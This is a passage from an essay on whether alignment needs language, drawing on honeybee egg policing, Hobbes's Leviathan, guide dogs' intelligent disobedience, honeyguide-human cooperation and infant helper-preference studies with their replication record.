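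### Honeybees that remove each other's eggs

Cooperation among relatives may also need enforcement. Worker honeybees cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker is related to her own sons by 1/2 and to the queen's sons, her brothers, by only 1/4, so she would do best genetically if the colony raised her own sons.

A worker's genetic interest in other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen has mated with. A worker is related by 3/8 to the son of a full sister and by 1/8 to the son of a half-sister. If m fathers contribute equally, the average is 1/8 + 1/(4m). With two fathers this is 1/4, the same as for the queen's sons. Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, and at ten the average is 0.15. Workers are then more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's, so each gains if the others' eggs are removed.

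Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported in 1989 that honeybee workers removed almost all worker-laid eggs within a day but left many of the queen's male eggs. Only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Some biologists have suggested that workers remove these eggs partly because they are less likely to be viable than the queen's, so relatedness may not be the whole explanation. When a colony loses its queen and cannot replace her, workers stop removing each other's eggs and many start to lay.

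### Hobbes's answer

Thomas Hobbes addressed a similar objection in 1651. He held that people cannot live together in peace unless they fear some common power. In chapter 17 of *Leviathan* (*Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, Standard Ebooks), he admits that someone might ask why people can't live like bees and ants, which are sociable although they have no government and no speech for telling each other what would serve the common good.

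Hobbes gives six reasons why bees and ants can live together without a common power and people cannot. Unlike people, the insects do not compete for honour. Their private good is the same as their common good, while people enjoy having more than others. They lack reason, so they find no fault with how their society is run. They have voices of a sort but lack the "art of words" that people use to make good look evil and evil look good. They take no offence at their fellows as long as they are comfortable. Finally, their agreement is natural, whereas people agree only by covenant, which is artificial and needs a common power to make it last.

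The egg-removing bees count against the second reason, since a worker's private interest does differ from the colony's. The fourth reason is a problem for anyone who thinks of language mainly as a cure for misalignment, since a cuckoo that could talk would probably use language to deceive. LaCroix, who denies that language is sufficient, can accept the fourth reason.

LaCroix could use Hobbes's sixth reason to defend the necessity claim. He could say that insects never had an alignment problem to solve, because evolution gave them compatible interests, and that creatures whose interests differ have to make agreements, which require language. But Hobbes also thought that agreements need enforcement: "covenants, without the sword, are but words". And cleaner fish don't fit his contrast between natural agreement and covenant. The cleaner and the client want different things, so their agreement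 is not natural in his sense, and it rests on enforcement without any covenant.

### Answers to the five questions

A parent serves the needs of the young in its nest, even when they are not its own. Worker ants that remove eggs laid by other workers serve their relatives' interests on average, but act against the interests of the worker that laid the egg. A cleaner fish serves its client's interest in losing parasites, while a male cleaner that chases his partner serves his own interests.

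A mammal mother plausibly cares for her young because she is attached to them. Hamilton's rule explains why selection favoured this motive, but that does not make the motive selfish. It is doubtful whether ants and bees have motives at all. The cleaner fish wants to eat and to avoid being chased. Under the broad definition of alignment, its conduct partly fits the client's values, but its preferences do not.

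The signals are a cry, a scent, a jolt, a chase or a departure, none of which needs grammar. They work because the receiver can try again within seconds or minutes. They carry little information about the sender's identity, which is why birds of other species feed cuckoo chicks.

Both arrangements are dependable only under the conditions that produced them. Parents can make great sacrifices for their young, but kinship gives them no reason to help an unrelated animal, and a parent may abandon one offspring to benefit another. Enforcement handles conflicts of interest better. Cleaners almost always cooperate with predatory clients, perhaps because those clients could eat them. But the females kept cheating when the partition was in place. It is doubtful that any of these penalties amounts to a norm, and *Human and nonhuman norms* puts the clients' punishment of cleaners on the lowest level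 of its scale.

No language, human or animal, plays a part in how warblers, bees or reef fish treat one another. Bshary and Grutter's cleaner fish learned from feeding plates that followed rules designed by people, but those rules copied what client fish already do on the reef.

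## Dogs and honeyguides: animals that work with people

A blind woman tells her guide dog to go forward, and the dog stands still because a car is turning into the road. She has delegated part of a task to an animal that cannot talk, which is the situation LaCroix's argument is about. According to *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page by the American guide dog school The Seeing Eye, the handler listens to the traffic and gives the command when cars are moving parallel to the crossing, while the dog watches for cars that turn or run the lights. The two also have different information, since the woman can't see the car and the dog may not know where they are going. They coordinate through a harness and a few spoken commands.

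### How dogs came to fit human purposes

Breeding can change how an animal feels about people. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the researchers bred only foxes that were friendly towards an experimenter, for example by whining and wagging their tails. These were about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation. Most of the original foxes had been fearful or aggressive. According to *Human Social Evolution*, their descendants sought out human contact within several generations, and their hormonal stress system had become less active. They also had floppy ears, curly tails and shorter snouts.

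Critics of the experiment include the biologist Kathryn Lord and her colleagues. The founders were not wild, since fur farmers had bred foxes in captivity for about 50 years, and *Fear and Foxes* traces some of their ancestry to Prince Edward Island in Canada. Lord's team argues that the founders already had some of the physical features that others attribute to selection for tameness, and that the experiment started from a few unusually friendly animals. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* also describes the replies, including Melinda Zeder's point that finding these features in the founders cannot show that domestication doesn't produce them. Most of this dispute is about physical features such as ears and tails. The change in behaviour matters more for alignment, and the criticism of that change implies only that the breeders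 started with foxes that were already unusually friendly.

A tame fox likes people, but it doesn't do a job for them. Breeding can also give an animal a more specific aim, such as herding. *Environmental Factors Associated with Success Rates of Australian Stock Herding Dogs* describes a survey of 812 people who work with these dogs. On average, they said that 80% of the dogs they acquired became successful workers. Of 864 dogs they had recently dismissed, 54% were dismissed for lack of instinct or natural ability and only 9% for training problems. Owners may blame a dog's instincts for their own poor training, but the figures suggest that a trainer mostly directs an urge to herd the dog already has.

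Upbringing matters too. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* reports that some dolphins, seals and socialised wolves make sophisticated use of human signals, typically after long and intensive contact with people. An animal can therefore learn to understand human signals without having domesticated ancestors. *Emotional Contagion From Humans to Dogs Is Facilitated by Duration of Ownership* links longer ownership to a stronger tendency in dogs to catch their owner's emotions.

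### Raising and training a guide dog

Guide Dogs, a British charity, breeds most of its own puppies. Caron-Lormier, Harvey and colleagues (2016), in *Using the incidence and impact of behavioural conditions in guide dogs*, divide their preparation into five stages. After breeding and early socialisation, a volunteer raises the puppy from eight weeks old until it is just over a year old. Basic training starts at about 14 months and advanced training at 18 months. At about 20 months, the dog begins training with its future owner. Most dogs that qualify retire at about ten and a half.

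Many dogs in training never qualify. *Enhancing the Selection and Performance of Working Dogs* reports that 50–70% of assistance dogs are released from training, and up to 80% of dogs from shelters. In *Predicting guide dog career success using machine learning and large language models*, Solomon, Shamis and colleagues (2026) examined records of 990 dogs at an Israeli centre. Only 314 became guide dogs or joined the breeding programme, although some of the rest went on to other assistance work. High failure rates partly reflect strict standards. *Rejections in an non-purpose bred assistance dog population* reports a rejection rate of only 40% for dogs from the general population, and suggests that organisations with their own puppies can be stricter.

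Qualified dogs can fail as well. Caron-Lormier and colleagues studied 7,770 guide dogs that had either retired from old age or left early because of their behaviour. Of these, 1,305 (17%) left early. The most common reasons were anxiety about their surroundings (321 dogs), unwillingness to work (311) and fear or aggression (226). A smaller study by Lloyd, Budge and colleagues (2016), *An Investigation of the Complexities of Successful and Unsuccessful Guide Dog Matching*, found that people had returned 43 of 118 guide dogs before retirement age, 26 of them for behavioural reasons.

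These figures rule out any general claim that dogs fit human purposes. They also show how much of the fit comes from selection. People cannot explain to a dog what they want, but they can keep the dogs that do it and rehome the rest.

Trainers also have to make sure a dog learns the right lesson. *Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) draws on lectures by Jack Humphrey, head trainer at The Seeing Eye, to describe how the school did this in the 1930s. New instructors wore a blindfold day and night for a month. They then took it off but had to walk as if they still couldn't see. If the dog failed to stop at a kerb, the instructor stumbled over the kerb, and if the dog passed too close to a pedestrian, the instructor walked into the pedestrian.

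Humphrey forbade instructors to turn a shoulder to avoid the collision, because the dog might learn to respond to the turn instead of the pedestrian. It would then seem well trained until it worked with someone who couldn't see the pedestrian coming. This is a practical version of the ambiguity LaCroix finds in learning from behaviour, since the dog's experience fits more than one lesson. The instructor deals with it by removing the misleading cue, without explaining anything to the dog.

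### Refusing a command

The Seeing Eye used the term "intelligent disobedience" for a guide dog's refusal to obey a dangerous command. Humphrey wanted instructors to give commands in a warm tone, so that the dog would treat them as requests to carry out only if it was safe. A dog that always obeyed would be worse aligned with its handler, because it would obey even when she unknowingly told it to walk in front of a car.

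Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, by the trainer Pat Miller, explains how trainers teach this today. They first reward the dog for moving forward on command. Once it does this reliably, they place an obstacle in front of it, give the same command and reward it before it can take a step. They touch the obstacle so that the dog connects it with standing still, and encourage the dog to find a way round. Narrow gaps and traffic come later. Trainers used to teach this through unpleasant experiences, such as rapping on the obstacle with a cane or walking the dog into a moving car.

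Described this way, the refusal could be just a second trained rule, to go forward on command unless there is an obstacle. Avoiding cars is also in the dog's own interest. Miller argues that the dog has to consider some hazards from its handler's position, because it can easily walk under a branch that would hit her in the face. But trainers also practice with low branches, and the dog may simply have learned to stop for branches at a certain height.

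One way to tell would be to change the handler. Suppose a padded branch hangs 1.6 metres above the ground, where it would hit a tall adult but not a child. A dog that has learned to stop for branches at that height should stop with both people, while a dog that considers its handler's safety should stop only with the adult. The first walk with each person would be the most informative, because after a few bumps the dog could learn a separate rule for each.

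Another test would make standing still the dangerous option. The handler tells the dog to wait, and a padded beam swings slowly towards her head, well above the dog. A dog that has only learned when not to go forward has no reason to move. If it pulled her out of the way without being trained to, that would be good evidence that it understood what the refusals were for. Guide dogs sometimes take control in this way. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) gives the example of a dog that pulls away from an obstacle in the road, but trainers could have taught it to do that.

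Owners' experiences show that refusal works outside the training school, but do not establish why. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues interviewed 63 guide dog owners for *She's a dog at the end of the day* (2017). The owners praised safe behaviour in traffic more than anything else. One had twice told her dog to go forward and believed that its refusal had saved her from being knocked down. Others said their dogs were unpredictable in traffic, which they attributed to fear, distraction or being close to home.

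A refusal is also hard to interpret. *PTSD assistance dogs* lists disobeying, slowing down and taking unauthorised breaks among the ways dogs object to the work itself, for example when they are ill or too hot. A handler whose dog stops may not know whether it has seen a car or is objecting to the work. *Assistance dogs provide a useful behavioral model to enrich communicative skills* looks at dogs whose owners unknowingly give them an impossible task. The dogs' responses don't show the owner what is wrong. The dogs may look at the owner, come over or make a noise, but they may also yawn or sniff the ground, which could be a sign of confusion rather than a message.

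Some researchers want artificial agents to refuse commands as guide dogs do. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models the problem as a game between a human leader and a follower that knows more about the hazards. It finds that the follower's best strategy prevents harm even when no safe route to the goal exists. The hazards in the model never change, unlike traffic. The result also depends on what the modellers assume the follower wants, and it is uncertain what a real dog wants.

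### Trapped owners and guilty looks

Untrained pets offer better evidence about what dogs want, because nobody has taught them what to do in the test. In *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners*, Van Bourg, Patterson and Wynne (2020) gave 60 pet dogs a version of the test in which rats free a trapped cagemate. They used a large box with a light door that even a small dog could move. Each dog had three tests of up to two minutes, in varying order. In one the owner sat in the box and called for help, in another the owner sat in the box and calmly read a magazine aloud, and in the third the box contained food and the owner sat elsewhere.

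| | Released the distressed owner | Released the reading owner |
|---|---|---|
| 19 dogs that opened the box for food | 16 | 13 |
| 41 dogs that did not | 4 | 3 |
| All 60 dogs | 20 | 16 |

Most of the dogs that left their owners in the box probably didn't know how to open it, since few of them managed to get the food either. Dogs that had opened things such as bins and cupboards at home were four times as likely to release a distressed owner. If researchers don't test whether an animal knows how to help, they can easily conclude, wrongly, that it doesn't care.

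The evidence that distress made a difference is less clear. Van Bourg and colleagues report a significant effect after allowing for the order of the tests and each dog's ability to open the box. But the difference was only four dogs, and a simple exact test comparing each dog with itself could not give a p-value below 0.125, so the finding depends heavily on their statistical model. Two other results support an effect of distress. The dogs showed more signs of stress when the owner called for help, averaging 1.89 compared with 1.47 during the reading, on a scale from −1 to 4. They also got faster at releasing the owner in later tests, but only when the owner was distressed.

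Van Bourg and colleagues think most dogs opened the box to be with their owners, and that distress the dogs caught from their owners added to this motivation. The owners also petted and praised any dog that released them. Other tests have found less concern for people. Van Bourg's team describes an experiment in which dogs did not fetch help when their owners faked a heart attack, and another in which dogs gave food to familiar dogs but not to people. In *Dogs distinguish authentic human emotions without being empathic*, dogs spent more time in their owner's half of the room when the owner was sad, but they did not approach or touch the owner more often.

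In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested whether dogs that look guilty know they have done wrong, as many owners believe. She had owners forbid their dogs to eat a treat and then leave the room. While they were away, she controlled whether the dog got the treat, and she sometimes misled the owners about what had happened. Dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, especially if they had done nothing wrong. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015) likewise found that neither the misdeed nor the evidence of it affected the look.

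Dogs may still understand prohibitions despite these results. In *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*, dogs were much slower to take food after their owner said "Leave" than after "Go". But responding to a prohibition is different from feeling bad about breaking it. The guilty look seems to be a response to an angry person. According to *Owners’ Beliefs regarding the Emotional Capabilities of Their Dogs and Cats*, the lowered head and averted eyes that owners take for guilt are typical of a frightened or submissive dog. An owner who mistakes fear for remorse may scold the dog more and frighten it further.

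Misreading a dog can be dangerous for people too. *Owners' Beliefs* reports that most dog bites to children come from familiar dogs at home when nobody is supervising, and that the most common trigger is the child's behaviour towards the dog. Owners who see the dog as a family member may miss signs of discomfort or assume it would never hurt them. The dog may have given a warning, but even a simple signal can only help if the person understands it.

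### Honeyguides

The greater honeyguide, a wild African bird, works with people although nobody has bred or trained it to. It knows where wild bees nest and likes to eat beeswax, but it cannot easily get at the wax by itself. People can subdue the bees with smoke and open the nest with axes. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation* describes how honey-hunters call, whistle or bang on trees to attract a bird, which answers with a chattering call and flies towards a nest. The hunters follow it and take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. Claire Spottiswoode, a biologist who studies the birds, told Smithsonian Magazine that this is "an exchange of information for skills".

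Honey-hunters in Mozambique call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, compared this call with other human and animal sounds of similar loudness. The call raised the chance that a honeyguide would guide the hunters from about 33% to 66%, and the chance that they would find a nest this way from 17% to 54%. These figures suggest that when a bird guided them, hunters found a nest about half the time after other sounds and about four-fifths of the time after the call. The call may therefore help to keep a bird guiding as well as attract it.

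In 2023 Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood reported that honeyguides in Mozambique and Tanzania responded better to the local hunters' call than to the call from the other country. This suggests the birds learn which sound means a willing partner. They can't learn it from their parents, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests.

The signals are very simple. A nest could be in any of thousands of trees, too many for each to have its own call, so the bird goes to the tree and the hunters only have to understand that they should follow it. This method is limited because the hunters cannot ask the bird what it has found. *To Bees or Not to Bees* collects accounts from 14 African honey-hunting cultures in which honeyguides led people to other animals, sometimes dangerous ones such as lions or venomous snakes.

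Either partner can let the other down, since a honeyguide may stop guiding halfway and people may leave it no wax. *To Bees or Not to Bees* concludes that punishment is an unlikely reason for a honeyguide to lead people to lions. If the birds did punish people this way for leaving no wax, they would be enforcing cooperation as client fish do with cleaners.

### When only one partner has language

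The words people say to these animals work as simple signals. A handler understands "forward" as a word, but the dog only needs to connect the sound with an action. *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* reports that of 74 hunters who used sounds to keep a honeyguide's attention, 70 whistled and 26 spoke or sang to the bird. One reported phrase was "I will harvest and save some for you". The phrase is worded as a promise, but the bird cannot understand it, and other hunters keep the bird's attention by whistling.

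The people who produce guide dogs rely on language much more with one another than with the dogs. The transcripts of Humphrey's lectures run to about 3,000 pages. At The Seeing Eye in the 1930s, instructors matched each dog with a person they judged suitable, and new owners spent two days learning how to treat a dog before they met theirs. Afterwards, the owners sent in monthly reports. The staff could use language to fit a dog to the needs of somebody it had never met.

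Solomon and colleagues offer a rough measure of how much trainers' written comments add to numerical scores. They trained a program to use behaviour scores to predict which dogs would succeed. Given one successful and one unsuccessful dog chosen at random, it ranked the successful one higher about 73% of the time. Adding information from the trainers' comments raised this to 83%. The researchers think the comments record things that experienced trainers already take into account. The trainers' opinions may also have influenced which dogs passed, in which case the program was partly predicting the trainers' own decisions.

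LaCroix could argue that guide dogs support the necessity claim, because people needed language to align them. But this changes the claim. If robust alignment requires linguistic communication between the two parties, a well-matched guide dog and its handler are a possible counterexample, since they communicate only by simple signals. Guide dogs are not a counterexample if somebody only has to use language somewhere in the process, but that claim would be much less interesting, because an aligned agent would not need any language itself.

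Honeyguides are harder to explain in this way. Nobody trains the birds or chooses which ones breed. People may use language to organise a hunt, and some learn from their fathers how to whistle for the birds, but a child can learn a whistle by imitation.

### Answers to the five questions

A guide dog helps its handler get where she wants to go and keeps her safe, putting her safety first when the two conflict. This is closer to serving a person's values than handing over a dropped marker is. A honeyguide helps hunters get the honey they want, but only because it wants the wax.

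Food, praise, company and distress picked up from people all plausibly motivate dogs to help. It is an open question whether a guide dog also cares about its handler's safety for her own sake, and the tests with a branch and a beam could help answer it.

The handler gives the dog short commands and feels its movements through the harness. The dog can tell her to stop but not why, and she can't tell it about a change of plan for tomorrow. One owner interviewed by Craigon and colleagues complained that his dog decided for itself where they were going.

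Guide dogs can cope with some new situations: owners report that they find doors and shop counters in unfamiliar places. They are less reliable when their own interests interfere, and nearly every owner mentioned something that could distract their dog, such as food or other animals. Mistakes in traffic can be fatal, so by LaCroix's first measure, robust alignment there would have to be close to perfect. A good partnership may come close on an ordinary street, but partly because the handler is also listening to the traffic.

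Guide dogs depend heavily on other people's use of language, from breeding and selection to matching each dog with an owner. Pet dogs that free their owners depend on it much less, though they live among people who talk to them every day. Honeyguides depend on it least, because they respond to a call that needs no grammar and find the bees themselves.

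## Infants and toddlers: preferring helpers and giving help

Like pet dogs, babies live among people who talk, but babies soon learn to talk themselves. Researchers therefore have only a year or two to test what a child does without much language. They have used this time to study the ability to judge how others treat each other and the ability to treat others well. An adult can have either ability without the other. For example, someone who despises thieves may steal, and a generous person may be a poor judge of character.

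The necessity claim is mainly about how individuals act, but how they judge others matters too because it can keep those others helpful. Client fish, for example, leave a cleaner fish that bites them. If people prefer helpful partners from the start of life, everyone has a similar reason to be helpful.

### A puppet show about a hill

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed a puppet play to babies of 6 and 10 months. A wooden shape with large eyes tried to climb a hill and slid back. When it tried again, either a helper shape pushed it up from below or a different-looking hinderer shape pushed it down from above. The babies watched the two endings in turn until they had largely lost interest. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer to see which one each baby reached for.

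Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. If babies chose at random, 26 or more of the 28 would choose the helper in about one in 660,000 experiments. Babies showed no preference when the shapes pushed an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself, so they were not simply drawn to upward pushes. Other babies chose between one of the shapes and a neutral one that had neither helped nor hindered. At each age, seven of eight preferred the helper to the neutral shape, and seven of eight preferred the neutral shape to the hinderer.

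Hamlin and colleagues saw this as a crucial component of moral judgement. In a passage that Goldman quotes in *Origins of morality puppet show style*, they point out that the babies had no stake in what happened to the climber. But reaching for a character is weak evidence of approval. Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare reported in 2018 that bonobos in a similar test preferred the hinderer, perhaps because they are attracted to dominant individuals. Nobody concludes from this preference that bonobos think hindering is right.

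Damian Scarf and his colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2012. In the original show, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies might like whichever shape they associate with the bouncing. When Scarf's team made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied in 2015 that the climber's eyes in Scarf's show did not stay pointed uphill, so babies may not have understood that it wanted to reach the top. In her new version nothing bounced, and babies preferred the helper as long as the climber kept its eyes on the top, which suggests that babies can infer a character's goal from where it looks. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) also links babies' preferences to their understanding of a character's goal.

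### What happened when others repeated it

Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, closely repeated the hill experiment using animations from Hamlin's laboratory. They sent her videos of practice sessions with 24 infants, changed the procedure on her advice, and began only after she confirmed that the new version was close enough to the original. Of 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, 16 reached for the helper.

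Six short films may have been too few for the infants to learn who did what. Their looking time fell by only 22% over the session, whereas Hamlin had usually required a fall of 50%. But infants whose looking time fell further were no more likely to choose the helper.

A sample of 32 is also too small to show whether infants have a weak preference. A 2018 meta-analysis of 26 studies by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian found that, on average, 64% of infants chose the better-behaved character. The rate was 77% when one character gave something and the other took it away, 69% when one shared fairly and the other unfairly, and 63% when one helped and the other hindered. If the true rate is 63%, a study of 32 infants would get a statistically significant result only about a third of the time, and about 9% of the time, half or fewer of the infants would choose the helper. So the 50% result contradicts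 the original 93% much more clearly than it contradicts a modest preference.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (ManyBabies 4) reports a far larger experiment, run by 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants between about five and a half and ten and a half months old, and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Of those who saw the shapes push a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50% or from the other. If about half of the 567 saw the climber, the margin of error on the 49.34% is about six percentage points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile even with 63%.

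Defenders of the original finding point out that the ManyBabies infants watched a video instead of live puppets. PsyPost's article on the study, *Are babies moral blank slates?*, says this may change how babies engage with the characters. It also quotes Michael Frank, who founded the ManyBabies consortium, warning against concluding too quickly that the 2007 result was wrong. Hamlin herself was the senior author of ManyBabies 4, so hostility to the idea does not explain the outcome.

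Evidence that infants prefer helpers shown on video is mixed. Hamlin's laboratory, using animations that Schlingloff and colleagues later borrowed, found a preference for the helper in one group of 32 infants but not in two younger groups. Across the three groups, 59 of 96 infants (61%) chose the helper. Margoni and Surian found no difference between live and filmed shows, although most of the studies they analyzed used live ones. To settle this, several laboratories would have to randomly assign babies to a live or filmed version of the same show.

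Another reply is that the hill story is a poor choice. Hamlin and others have also used a ball show, in which a puppet drops its ball and another puppet either gives it back or runs off with it. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed films of it to 24 babies at home over a video call. Afterwards the helper and the hinderer appeared side by side for 30 seconds. The babies looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper, which is evidence that film can work.

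| Study | What the infants saw | Age in months | Preferred the helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin and colleagues, 2007 | Hill, live | 6 and 10 | 26 of 28 |
| Hamlin's laboratory, later | Hill, animated | 8 | 21 of 32 |
| Hamlin's laboratory, later | Hill, animated | 10 | 15 of 32 |
| Hamlin's laboratory, later | Hill, animated | Over 12 | 23 of 32 |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | Hill, animated | 14 to 16 | 16 of 32 |
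| ManyBabies 4 | Hill, filmed | 5.5 to 10.5 | 49.34% |
| Woo and colleagues | Ball, filmed | 11 | 22 of 24 (by looking) |

The last row measures looking time, which differs from the other measures because people look longer at things for many reasons besides liking them. The result also comes from the group that discovered the effect. Margoni and Surian found that Hamlin and her collaborators tend to get larger effects than independent laboratories. This may reflect skill with babies or some unnoticed bias, so many laboratories need to test the ball show, as they have the hill show.

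Woo and colleagues then made the puppets slightly less predictable. One puppet behaved the same way four times and the opposite way once, while the other always did the opposite of what the first usually did. When the inconsistent act came last, 27 of 48 babies looked more at the puppet that had helped more. Only one of the team's two main analyses found a preference, and the babies did not seem to notice the change. When the inconsistent act came first, the babies showed no sign of a preference. People are rarely perfectly consistent, so a preference that one inconsistent act can erase would be of little use for choosing partners.

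In 2025 Alessandra Geraci and her colleagues, including Hamlin, tested newborns about five days old. The newborns looked longer at animations in which one shape helped another up a hill than at ones in which it pushed the other down. There was no such difference when nothing in the scene seemed alive. Newborns that young can't have been taught to value helping, so the finding would be remarkable if it held up. But looking longer at helping doesn't necessarily mean preferring the helper, and the history of the hill show is a good reason to wait for other laboratories to repeat the study.

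The strong 2007 claim that nearly all babies prefer the helper in the hill show is no longer reasonable. A weaker preference, in some stories and at some ages, remains plausible. A rate of 63% would result if about a quarter of infants reliably preferred the helper and the rest chose at random. The true rate may be lower, because Margoni and Surian warned that researchers may have left negative results unpublished.

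It is also unclear what infants learn from such scenes. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggests that infants may take help as a sign that the helper cares about that particular character, not that the helper is good in general. Infants look longer when a puppet that has always helped someone suddenly hinders them, but either interpretation would explain this. Woo and colleagues cite several studies in which infants had expectations about how a helper would treat a stranger, which is better evidence that infants see something like a character trait.

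### What toddlers do for other people

The evidence that toddlers help is much stronger. Warneken and Tomasello's 2006 experiment, with the marker and the 24 children aged 18 months, used four kinds of problem. In some tasks the adult couldn't reach an object. In others something blocked him, as when he walked into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Sometimes his action went wrong, as when a book slid off the pile he was adding it to. In other tasks he used the wrong method. For example, he dropped a spoon through a hole in a box and tried to squeeze his hand in after it, apparently unaware of a flap in the side that the child knew about.

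In the control for the cabinet task, the adult bumped into the cabinet while trying to put the magazines on top of it, so opening the doors would not have helped him. The children helped reliably in at least one task of each kind, so their helping went beyond handing over objects the adult reached for.

The box with the flap is particularly relevant to LaCroix because it involves a small information asymmetry: the child knows how to get the spoon and the man does not. The child can act on this information by lifting the flap, without telling the man anything, but this works only while the problem is in front of them both.

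Warneken and Tomasello gave similar tasks to three young chimpanzees raised by people, with a familiar caregiver in the adult's role. The chimpanzees reliably fetched objects the caregiver was reaching for, but did not reliably help with the other kinds of problem. They may have been willing to help but unable to work out what the caregiver needed. The same limit seems to apply to the 14-month-old children, who also helped with reaching and little else. Three animals are too few for conclusions about the species, and these had spent years with people.

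Children might help because they hope for a reward. In 2008 Warneken and Tomasello tested this with 36 children aged 20 months. When the children helped, an adult gave some of them a cube they could use to make an attractive toy work, praised others, and did nothing for the rest. After all rewards stopped, children who had received nothing helped in 89% of trials, compared with 53% for those who had received cubes. Praise made little difference. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that the children began with a motive of their own, which the cubes had weakened. Alternatively, the children given cubes may have learned to expect them and lost interest when none came. Under either explanation, the unrewarded children were not helping to get a prize.

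In these tasks, children give up almost nothing by helping. In 2020, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan, Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff therefore tested whether 19-month-olds would give away food. An adult dropped a piece of fruit into a tray near the child. He then reached for it unsuccessfully with some children and made no attempt with others. Of the children who saw him reach, 58% gave him the fruit, compared with 4% of the others. The team then tested a different group of children just before their usual snack or meal. In this group, 37.5% gave him the fruit when he reached for it, and none did when he didn't.

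With about 24 children in each group, those figures amount to 14, 1, 9 and 0. The comparison within each experiment is convincing, since almost nobody gave fruit to an adult who didn't seem to want it. The drop from 14 to 9 might be due to hunger or chance. Either way, nine children gave away food they probably wanted themselves. Chimpanzees in the food experiments usually fed themselves when they could not feed both animals, although none of those tests closely matched this one. The toddlers' sacrifice was small, since they knew a meal was normally coming soon, but it was larger than the rats' loss of a chocolate chip.

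Other kinds of help are harder for toddlers. In a 2010 study by Margarita Svetlova, Sara Nichols and Celia Brownell, an adult revealed her need in steps, first with a facial expression, then with gestures, then by naming the object, and finally by asking for it directly. Children of 18 months readily helped her complete an action, such as clipping something together. They needed many more hints before they brought her a blanket when she was cold, and giving up something of their own was hardest. Children of 30 months needed fewer hints. Shivering doesn't show a child which object would help, as reaching for it does. The adult's words made up for what the younger children could not work out, which is the role LaCroix gives to language.

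### Hitting and grabbing

Toddlers also hit, bite and snatch. Richard Tremblay and his colleagues reported in 1999 that about 80% of 17-month-olds in a Quebec sample had used physical aggression, according to their mothers. Physical aggression is most frequent at around age two or three and then declines in most children. Audun Dahl found in 2016 that many children between 11 and 24 months used force on others without being provoked or seeming distressed. A child may, for example, pull a sister's hair to see what happens.

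These findings don't invalidate the experiments on helping, which show what a toddler can do when one friendly adult has a clear problem and nobody else wants the marker. The figures on aggression come from ordinary life, where two children often want the same toy. A parent judging how well a toddler's behaviour fits the household's values would have to consider both the helping and the aggression.

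They also suggest that caring about others is separate from understanding what hurts them. A one-year-old who bites out of curiosity may not know that biting hurts. A two-year-old who snatches a toy while the owner screams can tell that the owner is upset, but he wants the toy more. More communication would help the first child, but stopping the second requires changing what he wants or stepping in.

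### Are these children without language?

The children in these experiments understand more than they can say. In 2012, Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley showed babies between 6 and 9 months old pictures of foods and body parts while a parent named one of them. The babies tended to look at the right picture, though the effect was small. Knowing what "banana" refers to is much simpler than following a sentence, but the babies who watched the hill show were at about the age when children start to understand words.

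Many of the tests also involve speech. Before the infants in Schlingloff's experiment chose, an adult asked them in Hungarian whom they would like to play with. In Woo's experiment, a recorded voice asked the 11-month-olds, "Who do you like?" Infants that young probably hear such questions as friendly noise. Speech is less of a confound in the helping experiments, because most of the 18-month-olds who helped with the marker did so before the man said anything.

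What parents say at home is a bigger problem. By the time their children turn one, many parents are already asking them to fetch a shoe, thanking them and praising them in a delighted voice. Psychologists disagree about how much this encouragement contributes to children's helping.

Warneken and Tomasello think children have an early inclination to help, which upbringing later shapes. They base this on the combined evidence that helping appears early, does not depend on material rewards and seems to have a simpler counterpart in chimpanzees. In an experiment they published in 2013, two-year-olds helped just as much when a parent was out of the room as when a parent encouraged or ordered them to help.

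On the socialisation account, helping develops through interactions between children and their caregivers. *Early social-cognitive development as a dynamic developmental system* presents the version of Joscha Kärtner and Moritz Köster, who argue that child and caregiver jointly produce helping during the first two years. Encouragement and praise from caregivers early in the second year are associated with more helping. This correlation could also arise because children who often help give their parents more to praise.

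Dahl and his colleagues ran an experiment in 2017 with 69 children aged 13 to 18 months. An adult encouraged and praised half of them for helping, but not the other half. Among children under 15 months, those who got encouragement helped twice as often, and they went on helping more for several trials after it stopped. Encouragement had no effect on the older children.

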